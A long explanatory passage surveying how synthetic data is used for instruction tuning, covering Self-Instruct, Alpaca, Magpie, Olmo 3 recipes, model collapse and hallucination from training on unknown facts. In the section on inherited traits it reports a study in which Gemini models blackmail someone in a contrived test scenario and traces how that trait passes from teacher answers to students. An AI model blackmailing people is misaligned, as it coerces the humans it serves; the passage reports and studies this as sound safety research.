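Errors in the generated outputs still hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better. Adding more of the original data helped little beyond about 16,000 instructions. They also expect the method to work best on tasks common in pretraining text, and worry that it could reinforce a model's social biases.

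### Learning from itself or from a teacher

In the Self-Instruct experiment, GPT-3 was trained on data it had written. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from the same 175 seed tasks but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a much more capable model, write 52,000 instructions and answers. They then trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data. They simplified the procedure by requesting 20 instructions at a time, dropping the classification step and generating one instance per instruction. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100.

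In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Self-generated data mostly just makes a model's existing abilities easier to use, whereas a teacher's answers can contain knowledge and skills that the student lacks. They also reflect the teacher's own post-training. Alpaca, for example, learned from the answers of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and rankings. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* that models like Alpaca still depend indirectly on extensive human supervision.

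Alpaca gave short answers because its teacher, text-davinci-003, did, and a student model may pick up its teacher's opinions in the same way. Knowledge transferred less completely, and Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. The researchers restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its model to develop competitors.

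In *Self-Foveate* (Li, Lu and Zhao, 2025), GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 write the data used to train smaller models from other companies, despite the "self" in the name. The method generates questions from raw text by focusing on single details, links between scattered details, and figurative language. It then rewrites any question that the text can't answer.

### Making instructions harder

Self-Instruct has no way to control difficulty. *WizardLM* (2023) introduces Evol-Instruct, which has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder. The paper justifies using a model by arguing that people mostly write easy or moderate instructions, because few annotators are experts and hard instructions are tiring to invent.

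The researchers started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them in four rounds. In each round, software picked one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding complicated input such as a table or code. The vowel task might become a request for a word's length and number of vowels, not counting repeated letters (an invented example). The sixth prompt produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field.

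The researchers let each rewrite add only 10 to 20 words because they thought that filling the set with extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalise worse. ChatGPT then answered the new instructions, and the final set had 250,000 examples.

Software rejected a rewrite if ChatGPT judged that it added nothing, if the answer contained only punctuation and filler words, or if the new instruction contained copied phrases such as "rewritten prompt". It also rejected a rewrite if the answer contained "sorry" and was under 80 words, on the assumption that the instruction was too hard to answer. Brief refusals can also fit that description, so the rule probably removed many of the examples that could have taught a model to decline harmful requests.

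### Writing instructions for human text

A different approach is to keep human answers and generate only the instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, start from the idea that the web already contains good answers to many questions that nobody has written down next to them. Their method has three stages:

1. They train LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples from OpenAssistant in reverse, so that it learns p(x | y), the probability of an instruction given its answer. The resulting model then writes an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from web pages.
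2. They train another copy of LLaMA on the same examples in the normal direction. This copy rates each new pair on a five-point scale, and the researchers keep only the best.
3. They train LLaMA on the human examples and the selected pairs, have the improved model rate all the pairs again, and train once more on the new selection.

The strictest selection kept 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve. Adding more pairs improved the model only when the pairs had been selected for quality, and results then kept rising as the set grew. Li and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that a few thousand good examples are enough.

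People wrote the answers, so they contain errors from the web but nothing a model made up. They also don't read like an assistant's replies, so the researchers attached a different system message to each source. The message for the OpenAssistant examples was to answer in the style of an AI assistant, and the one for the web examples was to answer using knowledge from a web search.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) describes a later method that uses each web page in one of two ways. The page can serve as a draft answer, in which case a model writes an instruction to match it and then refines the draft. Or the page can be included in the instruction, as text to be rewritten.

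### Giving a chat model an empty user turn

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needs no seed tasks or source text. Chat models take input in a fixed template, with one marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the first marker. Because these models still work by continuing text, they generated a plausible user message. The researchers then submitted that message as a normal prompt and recorded the answer. By repeating this, they collected 4 million instructions with answers.

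SFT usually doesn't train a chat model to predict users' messages, so it isn't obvious why the model can write them. Xu and colleagues suspect that models partly memorise the instructions in their training data anyway. Pretraining may also contribute, because many people ask questions on the web.

A system message describing a maths tutor or a Chinese-language assistant leads the method to produce matching requests. Adding the user marker again after an answer produces a follow-up question, although the smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role.

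More than half of the requests in the set from the larger model were for information. A safety classifier flagged under 1% of the data as potentially harmful, whereas another filter flagged about 6% of the user turns in WildChat. The two filters aren't directly comparable, but generated requests seem much less likely to be harmful than real ones. A developer who relies on generated requests has to get examples of harmful requests from somewhere else.

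### Writing as someone else

When developers repeatedly prompt one model for new tasks, they tend to get similar ones. Persona prompts add a short description of a person and ask for a task that this person might set. In two invented examples, a retired bus driver who grows tomatoes wants a watering plan for a two-week holiday, and a tax accountant wants help with a spreadsheet. Developers can vary the subject and vocabulary with almost no effort by changing the description.

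*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the predecessor of Olmo 3, describes an SFT set of 939,104 prompts that combines existing datasets with data made using the persona method PersonaHub. The persona-based requests reflect a model's idea of what a bus driver, for example, would ask, so they can't replace evidence about what bus drivers actually ask.

### Answers that follow written principles

In the methods so far, the character of the answers depends on the person or model that writes them. Sun and colleagues' Self-Align method sets it with 16 written principles. One is that the assistant should discourage illegal or harmful activities. The researchers devised the principles themselves, drawing partly on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers after writing them. In Self-Align, the model chooses the relevant principles before it answers.

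The researchers generated the questions with Self-Instruct and added a second set on 20 kinds of question that a chatbot is likely to get wrong, such as those requiring legal expertise or real-time information. They then gave the LLaMA base model the principles and five worked examples. In one example, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. Before answering, the assistant writes "internal thoughts", where it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge apply.

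Before training, Sun and colleagues removed the principles, the examples and the internal thoughts, leaving 258,878 question-answer pairs. LLaMA learned to give such answers without the prompt, which was more than 1,700 tokens long. Its answers were often too brief, so the researchers prompted the trained model for longer ones and trained LLaMA again on those. The second round of training improved its writing but lowered its scores on several multiple-choice tests, including one of truthfulness.

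The whole process used fewer than 300 lines of human writing, so each line is influential. The researchers think a wider group of people should develop such principles in future.

The table shows who wrote each half of the data.

| Method | Instructions | Answers | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT, from Alpaca's instructions | ChatGPT | LLaMA |
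| Backtranslation | LLaMA, after training on human examples | People, on web pages | LLaMA |
| Magpie | Llama 3 chat models | Llama 3 chat models | Llama 3 base model |
| Self-Align | LLaMA | LLaMA, with principles | LLaMA |

Only Self-Instruct and Self-Align have a base model write both the instructions and the responses in its own training data. Magpie uses chat models that have already been through Meta's post-training, which used more than 10 million examples. A base model trained on Magpie's data therefore learns from the results of that post-training.

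### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

Recent open recipes mix these methods and rely heavily on teacher models. Ettinger and colleagues give a detailed account for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, whose demonstrations include the steps leading to each answer. They gathered prompts from existing collections and had two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, write most of the answers.

The developers checked answers differently depending on the task. For each Python problem, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For instructions with checkable constraints, a program verified each constraint. These checks largely solve Self-Instruct's problem of wrong outputs, at least where a program can recognise a correct one. The developers did not check answers to ordinary chat requests in these ways.

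The developers then filtered out incomplete or repetitive reasoning and data with unclear licences. They also tried to remove traces of the teacher models, including mentions of other AI developers and Chinese political values in the reasoning. Such filters can catch explicit statements but are unlikely to catch a slant in an answer's choice of facts.

The developers of OLMo 2 also filtered out mentions of a date after which a model has no knowledge, because they had noticed that such mentions went along with invented cutoff dates and answers beginning "As an AI language model". Self-Align's example about the president opens with the same phrase, so the OLMo 2 team had to remove a kind of answer that the Self-Align team had written as an example of candour.

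To choose the mixture, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Persona-based instructions with checkable constraints raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Nearly every category helped on some test, so the final set includes some of each. They also removed examples that shared at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences, since both collected and generated data can contain test questions.

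Requests from WildChat and OpenAssistant make up only 4% of the 2.27 million examples for the smaller reasoning model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that they make up roughly 14% of the SFT set for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning.

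## Human-written and model-written data compared

Models wrote most of the answers in Olmo 3's demonstrations and many of the instructions. Whether this has a downside depends on who writes the instruction and who writes the answer, two choices that the term "synthetic data" does not distinguish. Developers have tried all four combinations of human and model writers.

| | People wrote the answers | Models wrote the answers |
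|---|---|---|
| People wrote the instructions | InstructGPT's demonstrations, OpenAssistant | ShareGPT, WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Models wrote the instructions | Backtranslation | Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Magpie |

In SFT, the instruction determines which situations the model practises on, and the answer is the only part it learns to imitate.

### Self-Instruct against human-made data

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions that it had not trained on, with 100 examples of each. The score is ROUGE-L multiplied by 100, where ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's output and a reference answer. Self-Instruct also uses ROUGE-L as a filter.

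| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no further training | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on 50,000 examples from T0's human-made data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on other Super-NaturalInstructions tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and those tasks | 51.6 |

The rise from 6.8 to 39.9 exaggerates GPT-3's improvement because the baseline score was artificially low. GPT-3 tended to keep generating text after its answer, and the researchers gave it no stopping signal. Suppose the reference answer is "Positive", and the model writes "Positive" followed by 49 words of unrelated text. It scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 50), or about 4 out of 100, despite answering correctly. T5-LM, a base model with a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7 on the same test, so 6.8 can't be a fair measure of what GPT-3 could do. Much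 of the gain probably came from learning to give a short answer and then stop. That would also explain why the gains levelled off after only a few hundred instructions.

In the other rows, the model trained on Self-Instruct's data scored slightly higher than the one trained on T0's and almost as high as InstructGPT-001, an early version that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning. T0's data consists of academic tasks, which OpenAI had found to be a poor match for what users want, so the small lead over T0 doesn't show that GPT-3 writes better instructions than people do. A model trained on human-made data in the same format as the test scored almost ten points higher than the one trained on Self-Instruct's data.

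Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 new instructions for practical uses such as email, social media and programming, and rated the models' answers themselves on a four-level scale. If answers with minor errors count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within five percentage points of InstructGPT-001 and was far ahead of the copies of GPT-3 trained on T0's data or Super-NaturalInstructions. Two later versions of InstructGPT did better still. The raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they were judging a method that they or their colleagues had invented. The result is still striking, because only about half of the examples in the Self-Instruct dataset were fully valid.

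### Who writes the instruction

Self-Instruct's data differs from human data in both the instructions and the answers. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, separated the two by pairing human-written instructions with model-written answers. They took the opening messages of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic, which left 453,889 instructions. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then wrote one set of answers and Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote another.

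Magpie gets instructions by giving a chat model an empty user turn, and it has datasets made entirely by the same two models. This let Ma and colleagues change only the source of the instructions while keeping the answering model and the number of examples fixed. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on each set and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10.

| Who wrote the answers | Examples | Magpie's instructions | Human instructions |
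|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Each figure is an average over five runs, which typically varied by about 0.1, so the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. In a third comparison, with 300,000 examples, human instructions led by only 0.14 (6.54 to 6.40). A smaller Llama model had written Magpie's answers for that comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

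The evidence from other base models is weaker, because Ma and colleagues compared their full set with a smaller Magpie set whose answers came from the smaller Llama. Human instructions produced higher scores for Qwen-2.5-7B (7.10 vs. 5.61) and Gemma-2-9B (6.79 vs. 6.47), but the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.49 with human instructions and 6.85 with Magpie's. It did better with human instructions on first replies (7.50 vs. 7.16) but much worse on follow-ups (5.39 vs. 6.50). Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie set contains multi-turn conversations and theirs doesn't. That explanation is sensible but probably incomplete, since the other three base models did better on follow-ups with the single-turn human set.

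Why would human instructions work better? Ma and colleagues didn't test this. Variety is the obvious candidate, because thousands of users bring problems that a model is unlikely to invent, while more than half of the requests in one Magpie set simply ask for information. Two less interesting explanations could account for part of the lead:

- LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain some of MT-Bench's questions, which would favour the human set.
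- To match Magpie's 49,052 examples, the researchers kept the best-scoring ninth of their own data, as rated by a model. They borrowed the method from Magpie's developers, but a larger pool allows a stricter selection.

The GPT-4 judge may score long, well-organised answers higher, but this should matter less for the two comparisons in the table. In each, the same model wrote the answers on both sides, so the bias should affect both scores in much the same way.

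New answers raised scores roughly four times as much as human instructions did. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.10 when Ma and colleagues trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M with the original chatbots' replies. Choosing the best reply where an instruction had several raised this only to 4.15. Replacing the replies with new answers from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct raised it to 6.82, and new answers from Gemma raised it to 6.40. The judge's stylistic preferences matter more here, because the new answers differ from the old ones in style as well as accuracy. The old replies also came from models, many of them weak ones from 2023, so the experiment compares older models with newer ones. It does not test whether people would have written better answers than either.

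Ma and colleagues then used software to translate the instructions into Japanese and repeated the procedure. Four of the five base models trained on Gemma's answers beat their developers' official chat versions on a Japanese version of MT-Bench. All five also scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than copies trained on a Japanese Self-Instruct set that GPT-4 had written. For every base model, Gemma's answers made better training data than the much larger Llama's, although the two teachers' own scores differed by only about 0.3. A teacher's test score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well its students will do.

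The Japanese models handled roleplay, writing and science well but were weaker on Japanese history and social manners, which they could learn only from more pretraining on Japanese text. The translated requests came from the mostly English-speaking users of one website, and people in Japan may want different things.

### What imitation did and didn't transfer in 2023

In early 2023, several teams reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of this data was ChatGPT's answers to people's own questions, collected from ShareGPT and other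 public sources.

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers to 255 new prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet the models did not improve on any of the standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes got worse. These are the results on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
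|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set, mostly people's questions | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used a list 13% of the time, the model with the most imitation data 81%, and ChatGPT itself, asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model, asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its content was wrong throughout.

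Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors. The researchers also left coding questions out of the human evaluation because crowd workers couldn't reliably check them, though coding is one of the areas where the gap would have been clearest. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', which is a reason for caution about the 2.7-point gain that Ma and colleagues got from new answers, since that gain is based entirely on GPT-4's scores.

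ChatGPT wrote the 6,000 targeted questions, starting from ten examples, and they helped much more than tens of thousands of questions from real users. Real requests are a good sample of what people want from a chatbot, but for a narrow skill, it matters more that the instructions resemble the task than that a person wrote them.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would require enormous datasets that were more varied and of higher quality than any then available, and that better base models would help more than additional imitation. They noted that they had tried only SFT and only simple ways of collecting data. Developers have since done much of what the researchers thought necessary. Amazon's recipe uses more than a hundred times as many answer tokens as the largest imitation set in the study, and programs checked many of the answers in Olmo 3's demonstrations. Base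 models have also improved greatly.

With these changes, imitation now improves scores that style alone can't raise. For instance, training on persona-based instructions with model-written answers nearly doubled one Olmo 3 model's score on IFEval, which a program grades. This fits the older finding that targeted imitation works, since today's large datasets are mostly collections of smaller targeted ones. The 2023 results are no longer a good guide to the limits of model-written answers. The warning about evaluation still holds, because raters who like an answer's style may not notice that its content is wrong.

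### Traits that come with the answers

Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation models copied ChatGPT's refusals as well as its formatting, which made them less toxic. A teacher model's unwanted habits can spread in the same way. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported informal experiments in which deleting the training examples that showed a habit worked surprisingly badly as a remedy.

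The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, measured after SFT:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail is measured in a highly contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone.
- Negative emotion is how much distress or frustration the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

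To find out where the traits came from, the researchers trained several versions of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. One version used Olmo 3's original answers. For the others, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote new answers.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's data or the other two teachers, so those traits depended mostly on the source of the answers. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's and hardly changed with the teacher after that, so the choice of prompts seems to matter for it. A developer who replaces only the prompts or only the answers may remove some of a model's habits and keep others.

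The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and tried two remedies on the data with Gemini's answers:

1. They replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's and left Gemini's answers everywhere else. The date confusion disappeared.
2. They deleted those prompts and answers altogether. This had almost no effect.

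Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts where either model played a role. The reverse swap, using Gemini's answers for only these small groups and Olmo's for everything else, was also enough to produce the behaviours. Blackmail was especially easy to produce, since Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, under 1% of the total, increased it.

Deleting the examples that mention dates probably fails because no remaining answer shows the model how to treat dates, so its behaviour depends on what it learned from everything else Gemini wrote. Those other answers may contain milder versions of the trait that filters miss. Alternatively, training may push the model towards the kind of assistant that best fits the data as a whole, and an assistant that writes like Gemini in 9,266 answers will tend to treat dates like Gemini too. Google DeepMind's team couldn't tell which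 explanation is right. Replacing the answers works because it gives the model a different behaviour to imitate when dates come up.

The team calls the results preliminary, and they come from one student model. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so traits don't simply copy from teacher to student. The blackmail results are harder to interpret than the others because models trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail somewhat less often. But when they did notice it, they still blackmailed least often.

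The filters that Olmo 3's developers used to remove traces of its teacher models may therefore leave related behaviors behind. Having a person or another model write better answers to the same prompts seems safer.

### Training on model output again and again

Olmo 3's developers collected answers from fixed teachers and trained on them once. A different problem can arise when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the resulting gradual decline in performance. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues first formalised model collapse and showed it in OPT-125m, a small language model.

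Model collapse starts with the loss of rare content. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 uses okra, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 recipes. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses okra. If none does, a second model trained only on those recipes would have no examples of okra to learn from, and neither would any later model trained only on the previous model's output. Each generation can lose more content in this way.

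Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier experiments were unrealistic because each generation's output replaced all earlier data, whereas in reality new text accumulates alongside the old. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of stories of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse, and by the tenth generation one was producing text such as "sharing is always easy to share her meal with her mom". When they added the new stories to the old ones, performance on unseen stories stayed level or improved.

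They also proved a version of this for linear regression, where each model fits a line to data that the previous model generated. Let c be the first model's error and n the number of generations:

Replacing the data: error = c × n

Adding to the data: error ≤ c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65 × c

Each new generation adds its own random error, which carries forward in full if its data replaces all earlier data. If its data is instead added to a growing dataset and makes up 1/n of it, the error it contributes is divided by n², and the total never passes a fixed limit. After ten generations the error is 10c with replacement and at most 1.55c with accumulation, where c is the error from one generation's data alone. Replacing the data with a larger set of new model output each round slows the growth but doesn't cap it, because the terms are then c, c/2, c/3 and so on, and their sum has no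 limit. The language models also got worse more slowly when the replacement data grew each round.

Keeping the original data limits the damage but does not eliminate it. In the same study, image models trained on accumulated data still got slightly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone, because so much of that data is synthetic. Regularly adding new real data is also an effective protection. How serious model collapse looks also depends on how it is defined. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research literature, some of them conflicting, and concludes that the popular account is oversimplified.

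Model-written data can also protect against collapse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their "real" data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows in theory that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that this output ultimately comes from stable sources. The danger is a loop in which every source keeps drifting. Human data is valuable here because later models' mistakes can't change text that people have already written. It also covers rare subjects that a model may never have learned.

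In instruction tuning, a model's average score can rise while some of its skills get worse. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, estimated how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered individual skills in grade-school maths before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. The model improved at skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. A model that writes its own questions tends to produce more of the kinds it already answers well.

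They also compared human data with Self-Instruct's method on four reasoning tests. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Before | Human data | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 |

Human data scored higher in every comparison, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. But Luo and colleagues' own method, KITE, beat it with model-written questions, reaching 72.86 and 61.52 on the two Qwen models. KITE uses the questions a model gets wrong to identify the skills it lacks, then has the model write new questions on those skills. It keeps the questions on which the model's repeated answers disagree moderately, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. A stronger outside model checked the answers for every method, so the models didn't improve entirely by themselves. Still,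 the result suggests that human questions mainly add coverage on such tests, which developers can also get by having a model write questions on the skills it lacks.

### Whether human data is still human

Developers who want fresh human data usually pay contractors for it, and some contractors use a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said companies had dismissed people for using AI, and one source said this happens "all the time". Another shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

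Contractors who review other contractors' work largely have to guess who used AI. An internal document forbids them to use AI detection software because it is unreliable, so they look instead for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are also forbidden to tell suspects what gave them away, since that would make AI use easier to hide. These methods will catch careless users first, so the number of dismissals is a poor measure of how much AI-written work gets through.

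Estimates of how much AI-written text reaches chatbots' training data are poor. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, summarises a New Scientist investigation which found that many people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots for their tasks. Equity Mates' *the people paid to train ai are outsourcing their work to ai* cites an older estimate that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work in one sample. Neither result shows the amount for any particular chatbot today.

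Undeclared AI use is worse than ordinary synthetic data in that the developer has paid for human work and doesn't know which model, if any, wrote it. A developer who chooses a teacher model can test it for unwanted traits, check its answers and record which examples it wrote. Google DeepMind's blackmail result shows that answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts can be enough to affect a model's behaviour. Much of the contractors' work is rating and criticising answers, so comparison data is also at risk.

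Work that people do themselves isn't always careful, either. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random, or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. Picking the worst answer does more harm than choosing at random, but one person among hundreds of raters probably has little effect, as the contractor also suspected.

Companies keep buying human work because they want things that models can't yet supply. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes how Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals for training data, and cites reports that OpenAI is working with music students from Juilliard and former investment bankers. These projects mostly concern professional skills. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies should also pay for moral reasoning. The companies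 would hire scholars and moralists from many traditions to write out in detail how they would approach hard cases, and would record long conversations in which people with different ethical views play the assistant. Fair pay would encourage the writers to do their best, and part of the collection would serve as a test set.

The main argument for human-written data is that model-written documents on ethics are less varied and share recognisable phrases. This is plausible, because models drift towards what they already do well. A large company could also afford to have people write the documents. The post tentatively suggests at least two gigabytes of text, which is roughly 330 million English words. At 1,000 words an hour and $100 an hour, writing it would take about 330,000 hours and cost $33 million. Recording speech, at around 9,000 words an hour, would take only about 37,000 hours.

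Scholars would be strongly tempted to cheat, because a chatbot can produce a fluent essay in the manner of almost any ethical tradition, and reviewers would need to know the tradition well to notice. Someone would also have to decide which traditions to include and how much of each, and SFT on conflicting answers doesn't teach a model when to follow which. The post reports no experiment showing that such data would change a model's behaviour more than model-written reasoning does. Researchers could test this by reversing Ma and colleagues' design, keeping the moral questions fixed and comparing the scholars' answers with a model's as training data.

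## Effects on truthfulness

Chatbots sometimes state invented facts with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Both demonstrations and comparisons can make this worse. A demonstration may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, and training on it may teach the model to guess. A comparison can reward an answer that sounds right to the judge but is wrong, or one that tells the user what they want to hear.

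### Training on facts the model lacks

SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answer even when the model has no basis for it. If a labeller answers a question about a small town from personal knowledge, a model that has never learned the answer can reduce its loss only by memorising it or by becoming more likely to name a plausible place. Several researchers, including John Schulman of OpenAI, had suspected that training on such answers teaches models to make things up.

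In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They turned entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model already had, they asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples.

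| Category | When the model gave the right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer was right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most probable answer was right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples were ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | 36% |

They then trained the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on new questions. The training data didn't contain the answers, so the scores measure how well the model still used what it had learned in pretraining.

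The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its performance on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and sets with more unknown facts gave clearly worse results. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the scores:

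accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. The coefficient of U is −8.3, so learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training, though the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0. For example, memorising where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

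The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on new questions from the highly known category was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes over the training data. Fifty passes is a lot, but OpenAI made 16 in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning stage, so the risk has some practical relevance.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of giving answers that aren't based on what it knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible mechanism from earlier research: the model becomes more likely to produce names from newly learned facts, even in unrelated contexts. The two explanations could both be true, and under either one, the damage would spread beyond the facts in the training set.

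Among familiar facts, those that the model retrieves only some of the time made better training data than those it knows well. Training on these "maybe known" facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. The practice seems to make retrieval more reliable, so SFT can teach more than a format even when it adds no knowledge.

One remedy is to filter out the unknown examples. Another is to keep the questions and change the answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a set in which half the facts were unknown. The table shows their results converted to shares of all test questions.

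| Answers to unknown questions in training | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The relabelled data cut wrong answers by more than half, but the model also declined to answer some questions it would have got right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, since a wrong answer does far more harm in medicine than in a trivia quiz.

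The study covers one model and very short answers, and checking a whole essay for unfamiliar facts would be much harder. Still, it helps explain why Raghavendra and colleagues' models learned many new facts from SFT on news events but kept inventing details.

### Letting the model supply its own facts

If the danger comes from training on facts the model doesn't know, developers can avoid it by having the model itself write the factual answers it is trained on. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024; a different Lin from the one behind URIAL) tested this first on biographies. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and reports the percentage that a reference source supports.

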